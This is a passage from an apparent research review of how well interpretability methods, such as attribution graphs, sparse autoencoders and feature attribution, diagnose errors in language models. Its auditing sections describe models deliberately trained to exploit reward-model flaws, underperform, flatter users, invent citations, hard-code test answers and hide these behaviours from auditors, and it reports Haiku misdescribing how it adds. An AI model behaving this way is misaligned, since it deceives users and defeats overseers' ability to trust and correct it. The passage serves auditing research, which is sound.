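Multiplying the two shares suggests that the method explained between one in eight and one in six failures. Most of the loss came at the second step. For about two thirds of the IFEval and GAIA2 failures, Tan and colleagues found no single token that would have corrected the answer. They could have been less strict about the choice of token, because when they tried other contrast tokens on 12 cases, about seven or eight of the ten highest-scoring words stayed the same.

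These explanations also depend on who is reading them. The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word, which a rater can only decide by judging how much weight the word deserved. Two raters sorted each case by whether the word scores explained the error, only the graph did, or neither did. Before discussing their definitions, they chose the same category in only 47–71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussion, they agreed on 88% of the coding cases.

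Hiding the highest-scoring tokens is a firmer test of the scores. It moved the model off its wrong choice in all 60 failures and took an average of 1.7 tokens. A plain gradient method needed 3.7 tokens and failed in two cases. The scores therefore identify words that matter to the error. However, moving the model off a wrong token is easier than getting it to produce a right answer, and the comparison did not include a control that hid random words.

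The method was least often useful on mathematics. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, the small model continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. Neither the word scores nor the graph explained the error, because the graph treats each hidden state as a single unit and the error presumably arose in a calculation inside one.

Even a successful graph can add little. In one case, the model had to repeat a request and then answer it. It should have begun the answer with a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First" instead. Word scores gave no clear reason, but the graph located the layers at which "First" began to score higher than the brackets. In the prompt, "First" is the word that follows the request, so anyone who compared the output with the prompt would have suspected that the model had kept copying.

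Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the small model's IFEval failures. The larger models corrected most of them, and the words of the instruction now contributed towards the correct token. Tan and colleagues read this as evidence of real improvement. Some of the change follows from the method, since the scores divide up the logit difference and tend to turn negative whenever a model gives the correct token the higher logit. The change in the instruction words' contribution is better evidence of improvement than the fall in the total score.

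### Features and attribution graphs

To see inside a language model, researchers need to divide it into units that people can name. Single neurons are a poor choice because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes a hidden state x, usually a few thousand numbers, and computes a much longer list of feature activations f, from which it rebuilds the hidden state:

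f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises many active features, so the network tends to describe each hidden state with a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and label the feature, for example as "Texas". The label is their interpretation, and two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain different features.

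A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced those connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates what the model's neurons compute. Theirs had 30 million features. An attribution graph for a prompt takes several steps:

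1. Run the prompt through the model, then through a replacement model in which features stand in for neurons.
2. Add error terms wherever the replacement differs from the original, and copy the original's attention patterns unchanged.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output.
4. Remove the weak connections, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
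5. Suppress or activate a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the answer. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model was using both an inference and a shortcut, and neither could have been identified from the correct answer alone.

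The fifth step matters because the graph describes the replacement, which only approximates the model. Because the attention patterns are copied, the graph also can't show why the model drew on one earlier word and not another.

### Invented answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or invent facts. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it replied that it could not name a paper with confidence.

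Lindsey and colleagues first worked out how Haiku declines a question. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name sounds invented, and Haiku did not recognize it. A group of features they labelled "can't answer" was active and received input from features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant, so declining seems to be the default. When the question named Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

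The interventions mostly fitted this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes answered with words suggesting uncertainty.

The same known-answer features were weakly active in the Karpathy prompt and inactive in the Batson prompt. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to name a Karpathy paper. The likely fault is that a familiar name switches off the default refusal even when the model lacks the fact requested.

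This account explains more than the wrong title alone does, and it suggests that the model may also invent answers to questions about minor facts concerning famous people. But the evidence covers very few names, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. A simple behavioural test could check the prediction by asking the model for papers by many famous and obscure researchers and counting how many it invents.

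### Mental arithmetic

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how, it describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The attribution graph instead shows two paths that combine to give 95. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, and the other works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

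The fault is in the explanation, which does not describe how the model added. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating the explanations in its training texts, and separately learned its own way of adding. The fault could not have been found from the output alone, because both the answer and the explanation are correct arithmetic.

The table feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the correct answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore helps determine the last digit even when the text contains no explicit sum, and a test made up only of sums would reveal little about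 where a fault in such a feature might do harm.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

The most convincing diagnosis comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model continuing one has to predict when the next break is due. This requires counting characters, but the model receives only numbered tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains.

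One prompt had lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line was 42 characters long and ended in "also called", and the next word was "aluminum". Adding a space and that eight-letter word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct output was a line break, which the model produced. Features for the length of the current line and features for the width of earlier lines together activated features for the space remaining. The model then compared that space with the length of the next word.

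Ten features track the current length, each active over a range of counts. On the word "called", for example, one that responds to about 35–55 characters and another that responds to about 45–65 were both active. Plotting the average hidden state for every count from 1 to 150 gives a smooth, twisting curve that fits almost entirely into six dimensions. To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count without changing the text:

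a_new = a − μ(old count) + μ(new count)

Here a is the hidden state and μ is the average hidden state for a given count. Swapping in a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing the six dimensions substantially worsened its predictions only where a line break came next.

Gurnee and colleagues then used the mechanism to look for an error that nobody had reported. The count depends on attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens. Several of these heads normally attend to the previous line break, where the count starts. The researchers searched other kinds of text for exceptions and found that in listings of changes to program code, some of the heads attended to the marker "@@" instead. Restarting the count there makes sense in such a listing but would be a mistake in ordinary prose, so they predicted that inserting "@@" into the prompt about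 aluminium would disrupt the line break.

Inserting "@@" misled the model about where to break the line, even though the line stayed the same length. The counting heads now attended to the "@@" as well as to the earlier line break. As a control, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that lowered the probability sharply mostly came from program code, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more. "@@" also misled the model when it was asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

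Few of the other diagnoses pass a test this hard, in which the mechanism is found first and the error is predicted from it. A behavioural tester would have had little reason to try "@@". But the control experiment was itself a behavioural test, and it revealed several damaging pairs without any inspection of attention heads. Someone who had thought of inserting random symbols into wrapped text could also have found the weakness. The internal analysis supplied the idea of inserting symbols and a reason why those from program code do the most harm.

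Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and by swapping activations, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. The model stores the character count along a curve, but a simple probe could read the count from the hidden states very accurately (R² of 0.985), which might have suggested that the model stores it as a single number along a line.

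Knowing the curve also doesn't give developers a better way to teach a model where to break lines. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers trained a model's hidden states to follow an ideal version of the curve. The states fit the curve more closely than they did after ordinary training on line breaks, but the model misplaced its breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training.

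### The comparison of 9.8 and 9.11

Some language models used to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a research organisation, diagnosed this error in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by examining its neurons instead of learned features. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had trained a second language model to write a short description of every neuron in the Llama model. These descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures, and users can search them to see which neurons were active when the model gave an answer.

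Some of the neurons active when the model compared 9.11 with 9.8 had descriptions about the attacks of 11 September, and others had descriptions about Bible verses. As a date or verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.8, which could explain the model's error. When Transluce switched such neurons off, the model gave the right answer. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a neuron often has several roles, and switching one off can help for a reason that its description leaves out. A tester could also check the explanation without examining the model's neurons, by comparing its errors on pairs of numbers that look like verses or dates with its errors on pairs that don't.

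### Auditing a model before release

Developers would like to use these methods to find faults before releasing a model. Lindsey and colleagues tried them on a test model with a deliberately trained fault. Developers often train language models using scores from a reward model, a second model meant to approximate human judgement. The test model had learned to produce features that reward models supposedly overrate, such as chocolate in recipes. It even produced some that its training had never rewarded.

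When asked for the top law schools, the model listed five and then reminded the user to call emergency services if they witnessed a crime. The researchers sampled 50 endings to this answer, of which 42% mentioned the emergency number and 56% urged the user to vote. Suppressing the features related to reward-model preferences reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. In another test, the same intervention reduced the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme after a poem from about 48% to 12%.

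A reader could tell that something was wrong with these answers without any graph. The new finding was that the features were active in every conversation, even those where no such preference applied, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had expected them to appear only when relevant. They suggest that auditors could look in this way for features tied to the assistant role, which may reveal a model's most deeply trained habits.

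The cause was less clear-cut when the model recommended chocolate for soup. Ordinary recipe features contributed most to the recommendation, and the reward-model features contributed only weakly. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so an auditor who saw only that result might have mistaken them for the main cause.

The researchers knew about the fault in advance, which made the exercise much easier than searching for an unknown one. They write that finding no problem in a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because their methods could easily miss the computation that mattered.

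### Failed attempts and simpler checks

The case reports on older classifiers gave no count of the searches that found nothing, but the reports on large language models are better in this respect. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say the published examples are a biased selection of the successes. The estimate is informal because they judged for themselves what was satisfying. It also includes many prompts that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't measure the share of faults that the method can explain. The study of benchmark failures comes closer to measuring that share, but only for small models and with a coarser method.

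Gurnee and colleagues advise studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer. Someone looking for failures has to start from tasks that the model does badly, so the mathematics errors that Tan and colleagues could not explain may be more typical of research on failures than line breaks are.

Practitioners seem to use simpler checks first. In *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) gave eight practitioners a toolkit that combined ordinary evaluation with interpretability methods, including the relevance scores that Tan and colleagues used. All eight began with a baseline evaluation, and they drew conclusions by comparing several samples and measures. They had little guidance on what the interpretability methods reveal or how to act on it, which limited how far they went. The study is small and concerns a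 prototype, so better tools might change the result.

Some simpler checks also test what causes errors. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) looks for recurring failure modes without examining the model's internals. A language model compares wrong solutions with correct ones and proposes what went wrong, such as a particular kind of condition in the problem. To test whether that condition causes failures, the procedure adds it to problems the tested model had solved, removes it from problems the model had failed, and measures how accuracy changes.

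Yang's method also checks written reasoning. It gives the steps, without the original problem, to a separate verifier that tries to carry them out. On a set of school mathematics problems, the verifier reached the right answer for 98% of the problems the model had solved. This shows that the steps are sufficient to produce the answer, but the model may have reached it another way. For example, Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would pass this check.

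## Experiments with planted faults and checks on the explanations themselves

Case reports don't show how many faults a method misses. Researchers can measure this by creating the fault themselves. They add a shortcut to the training data, train a model on that data, and confirm that the model relies on the shortcut before applying the explanation method. Repeating this for many texts or models gives a detection rate, and applying the method to models without the shortcut gives a false alarm rate.

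### Choosing a fault to plant

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) sets out what makes a good planted shortcut, or decoy. The model has to learn the decoy, so it must be simpler or more reliable than the intended way of doing the task. It should also look natural, because otherwise people will notice it in the raw texts and the experiment won't show whether they needed an explanation.

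An earlier decoy inserted the word "text" at a random place in positive sentences from film reviews and "video" in negative ones, which produced phrases like "take text the movie to a higher level". Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative sentence containing "movie" from the training data. The remaining sentences were ordinary English, but "movie" now appeared only in positive ones. A BERT model trained on them correctly classified 47.5% of the test sentences containing "movie", about chance. Such sentences made up less than 3.3% of the data, so the fault could lower the model's overall accuracy by less than two points.

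The fault is hard to find with explanations for the same reason. Integrated gradients made it obvious, but only in sentences containing "movie". Someone picking sentences at random would need at least 21 for an even chance of seeing the word. Many evaluations skip this search by showing people only affected texts, so they may overstate how useful a method would be in practice. Idahl and colleagues proposed a collection of such decoys but did not compare methods on them.

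### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did make the comparison. They planted made-up words in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, using three kinds of shortcut:

- Single word: one made-up word marks one label, and another marks the other label.
- Word in context: these words determine the label only if a third made-up word is also present.
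- Ordered pair: when two made-up words both appear, their order determines the label.

The altered examples added 20% to each dataset. On a test set built around the shortcut, models trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, so the planted words must have determined the predicted labels. On the ordinary test sets, accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, a drop unlikely to make a developer suspicious.

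Each method then ranked the words of a text. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of top places that went to planted words, counting one place for a one-word shortcut and two for a two-word shortcut. The table gives the range of precision over the three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. "Gradient length" is the length of a word's gradient, viewed as an arrow. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the word and adds up the results. The figures for integrated gradients and LIME come from one of the better settings.

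| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

Gradient length was the best method for BERT and often the worst for the LSTM. A precision near 0.5 on a two-word shortcut usually means that the method ranked one of the words at the top and the other much lower. In the toxic comments, a reader would have had to go down 26 words on average in the LSTM's gradient ranking to see both parts of a word-in-context shortcut, compared with two words in BERT's.

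Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the values in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. With integrated gradients, precision on one BERT task fell from 0.71 to 0.14 when the neutral baseline changed from the mask token to the padding token. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut cannot tell which setting is right. In one film review that mentions Eastwood, gradient length gave the name the highest score, LIME and gradient × input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle.

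These results come from a single training run per model, and the planted words were easy to detect because they occurred nowhere else. Many real shortcuts, such as the overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues tested with HANS, have no single word to highlight. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people would recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

Planting a shortcut avoids a weakness of the usual test of faithfulness, which deletes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the model's confidence falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a model that looks for security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words scored highest by either plain gradients or integrated gradients lowered the model's confidence by 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Random deletion produces text unlike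 anything the model has seen, so the fall is weak evidence of which words mattered. One of the paper's alternative tests trains a planted trigger into a model in stages and checks whether the explanation shifts towards the trigger as the model comes to rely on it. In an example with an image model, the correlation between the explanation's shift and the model's reliance on the trigger was 0.98 for plain gradients and 0.61 for LIME.

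### Inspectors who do not know what to look for

Precision can overstate how well an explanation reveals a fault, because whoever calculates it already knows the planted word. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied the case where the inspector doesn't know what was planted. Its experiments used images rather than text, with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs sorted by breed. In the training data for a faulty model, the images of one class carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A model counted as faulty if adding this signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if no signal moved more than 10%.

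Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from four gradient-based methods with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The faulty models' maps scored between 0.47 and 0.88, so the methods do highlight a visible tag. However, maps from the normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.41 and 0.81. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal model (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71). A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably showed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

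An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at images without one. For three of the four methods, the faulty model's maps of such images were only weakly similar to the normal model's (0.32–0.42). That difference would be of little practical use, because a developer rarely has a fault-free copy to compare with, and the maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, which average gradients over slightly noisy copies of an image; a ranking of influential training images; or TCAV scores, which measure how much a model relies on concepts the user defines in advance.

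| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been warned. This is slightly too harsh, since every type of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating by a point. But a rating of 3 is not a rejection, and the influential images lowered the normal model's rating just as much. Only warned participants with TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspect concept first. The experiment used images, and its blurred backgrounds are roughly comparable to grammar or word overlap in text.

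### Language models with planted behaviours

Auditing games apply the same design to language models. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group has to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 game in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. In another game, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer.

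AuditBench replaces the teams with a language-model agent that can start afresh each time. Its 56 main targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering the user, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, using a milder or a stricter method.

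The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the agent read how the target continued them as plain text. The tool did not use the target's internals. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

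The five interpretability tools did worse. They helped most with targets that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stricter training, the agent did three to four points worse with them than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of target. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, did the most harm when the researchers used it to make targets more honest. The targets then often admitted to faults they didn't have, the agent followed these false leads, and overall success fell to 22.3%.

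Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features from a sparse autoencoder. Those features led it to ask about AI policy. With tools that only generated varied prompts, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

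In other cases, the agent failed to use evidence it had. One target faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same features. The researchers also used a ready-made dictionary for the original Llama model, which may lack features for what the extra training added. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops naturally.

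### Explanations of retrained models

Each planted fault requires a new model. It takes less work to check whether an explanation stays the same when it should and changes when it should. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. The two models in a pair gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. For each text, they listed the quarter of words ranked most important for each model, then calculated the percentage of words on either list that appeared on both. Identical lists score 100, and two random lists would score about 14. They also compared each trained model with an "untrained" one, whose final layers still had random values.

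| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

These are averages over four datasets and four types of model. With plain gradients, a trained model's explanations resembled its twin's only as closely as they resembled an untrained model's. Only SHAP showed a clear difference between the two comparisons. However, the untrained models still had the trained model's encoder, the large network that processes the text before the final layers choose a label. The gradient scores may mostly reflect this encoder, which would make the similarity less surprising but would still limit what the scores reveal about the final decision.

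The disagreement between trained twins is harder to interpret, because two models can reach the same labels in different ways, as McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT seem to have done. If one twin relies on "superb" and the other on "excellent" in the same review, a faithful method should give different explanations. Zafar and colleagues count the disagreement as a failure, because they expect models with the same predictions to get the same explanation, but they also suggest that such redundancy in text could be a cause.

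*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this conflict as a theorem, with a computer-checked proof. When features are closely correlated, equally good models can rely on them in different orders, so a ranking that stays the same across models must be wrong about some of them. The only way to avoid the conflict is to leave such features unranked relative to each other.

Other studies found that the stability of explanations also depends on the unit of text scored and the explanation method. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of words. In one comparison of trained twins, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of cases. Sentence-level explanations were mostly more stable than word-level ones with SHAP, but the results with integrated gradients were mixed. A text also has far fewer sentences than words, which makes identical lists more likely. *Measuring the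 Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) repeated the test on ten copies of BERT with ALTI, a method that tracks how information from different words mixes inside the network. ALTI gave more stable explanations than gradients did.

Zafar and colleagues also ran the deletion test on the untrained models. Every method beat a random ranking at finding the words whose removal changed the label. A faithful method should do so, because a network with random final layers still reacts to some words more than others. A good result on the deletion test therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything sensible.

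### Sparse autoencoders that change with training and data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values, and matched their features one-to-one. A feature counted as shared if the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back both pointed in a similar direction to those of its match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

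For a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% were. Adding more dictionaries increased the overlap slowly, and with nine for Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in just one. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training and an older autoencoder design increased the overlap.

Features that appeared in only one dictionary tended to be harder to label, but some had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no real counterpart in the second dictionary. Failing to find a worrying feature in a single dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, because another training run might have produced it. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete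 list of the features the model uses.

Dictionaries agree more when they are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet even the 5-million-token dictionaries rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token one, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that another run would find the same features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually match, but only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. Since Paulo and Belrose got different dictionaries from identical data, real training evidently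 doesn't meet both conditions.

This instability may be less serious than it seems. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and fell into groups that did recur as a whole. This suggests that two dictionaries may divide the same region of a model's activations in different ways. An auditor who depends on one named feature still may not find it in another dictionary.

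Features also depend on the kind of text used to train the dictionary. Lee and colleagues report that Kissane and colleagues (2024) identified a feature for refusing requests in chat data, but it did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. They also describe probes that Kantamneni and colleagues built from sparse-autoencoder features. The probes looked promising when data was scarce or partly mislabelled, and could help uncover defects in datasets, but they often failed on out-of-distribution data, which is the most important case when searching for brittleness.

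The labels on the features add another source of error. Dictionaries are too large to read by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each feature and usually have a language model grade the description too. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding where these descriptions fail. Some descriptions miss a shared spelling pattern or the topic of the texts. In other cases no description could be right, because the feature responds to unrelated texts or because two features divide one concept arbitrarily. For instance, a feature that seems to stand for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate feature activates on that word instead. Someone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the initial letter.

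### What a feature score cannot establish

The failures described so far concern particular methods and models, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit for methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

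A model with a single input shows why these properties cause trouble. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. By completeness, the score must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Now take two models:

- Model P always outputs 0.
- Model Q outputs 0 at the baseline, falls steadily to −1 at 0.8, then climbs back to 0 at 1 and continues upwards at the same rate.

P and Q both get a score of 0. Near the actual input, P's output does not change, but raising the input by 0.1 increases Q's output by 0.5. Reading a score of 0 as "this input doesn't matter" would therefore be right for P but wrong for Q. The question was how the model behaves near the actual input, but the score depends on its behavior all the way back to the baseline.

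The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Choose any two ways in which the output might respond to one feature near a given input. For any score, there is a model of each kind that receives exactly that score. A person who has only the score therefore can't reliably tell them apart. In symbols, for any rule that turns scores into verdicts,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the probability of clearing a model that doesn't, each measured on the model where it is lowest. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both, which is as good as the theorem allows.

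The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to vary freely outside that range, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The proof doesn't directly cover features that record only whether a word is present, because they have just two values. It does apply to integrated gradients when the question concerns small changes in the numbers that represent a word.

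Some approaches avoid the theorem's limits. Most attribution methods give the right answer for a linear model. The plain gradient is also accurate for a small enough change, because it measures exactly how the output responds nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then changing the feature and running the model many times to see how the output responds. For text, this amounts to behavioural testing directed at a particular suspected fault.

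A worst case may not be typical, and training might never produce a model like Q, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction for the model's response 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and tested whether explanation methods could identify if the output was sensitive to a feature and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was near chance on images.

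Results were better for the planted words in text classifiers, where integrated gradients found every single-word shortcut in the LSTMs. The two findings are compatible. A planted word that decides the label accounts for most of the difference between the model's output on the text and on a blank baseline, so a complete method is likely to give it a high score. Bilodeau and colleagues studied small changes to ordinary features, where completeness does not help in this way. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, so experiments have to show where a method works.

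### Three standards for an explanation

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for claims about how a model works. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method identifies the same mechanism across runs and on somewhat different data. It is predictive if it implies how the model will behave in untested conditions.

Their example is a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron determines the masculine form. The neuron might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person being male. Both explanations fit every training example, and a researcher could reproduce either one on more text of the same kind, but they make different predictions for a doctor who is a woman.

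Lee and colleagues evaluate four families of methods. Concept bottleneck models first predict expert-defined concepts and then base the output on them. Attention explanations show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token.

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
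| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

No family meets all three. The entries are judgements in a position paper, not measurements, and the experiments above bear mainly on the first row. That row's "no" for reproducibility holds for whole dictionaries, since two training runs shared only 30–42% of their features. It is too strong as a claim about every feature, because some recurred in all nine of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries. Probes get a "yes", but a reproducible result can still lead to the wrong description. Gurnee and colleagues' simple probe for character counts was very accurate but did not reveal the curve behind those counts.

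The table omits feature attribution, the most tested family of methods. It would be a "yes" for falsifiability, since planted words can prove a ranking wrong, as they did for gradient × input on BERT. Its reproducibility varies with the method and the model. Its predictions have a mixed record. Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to anticipate which added phrases would cause errors, but the same method was close to guessing on Bilodeau and colleagues' networks.

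A single explanation can also be more reliable than others produced by the same kind of method. Gurnee and colleagues' account of line breaks used features from a learned dictionary, but it held up when they intervened on the model directly, and it correctly predicted the problem with "@@".

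## Studies of whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be of no use to the person who reads it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers show them to people and measure what those people then do. The studies measure three different outcomes:

- Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output.
- Error detection is how well a person can tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones.
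- Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Someone who knows that model A's output depends only on whether a review contains the word "friend" can predict all its outputs, even for reviews in a language they can't read. They also have to understand the reviews to detect its errors. A person who suspects an error may still accept the model's output if they doubt their own judgement.

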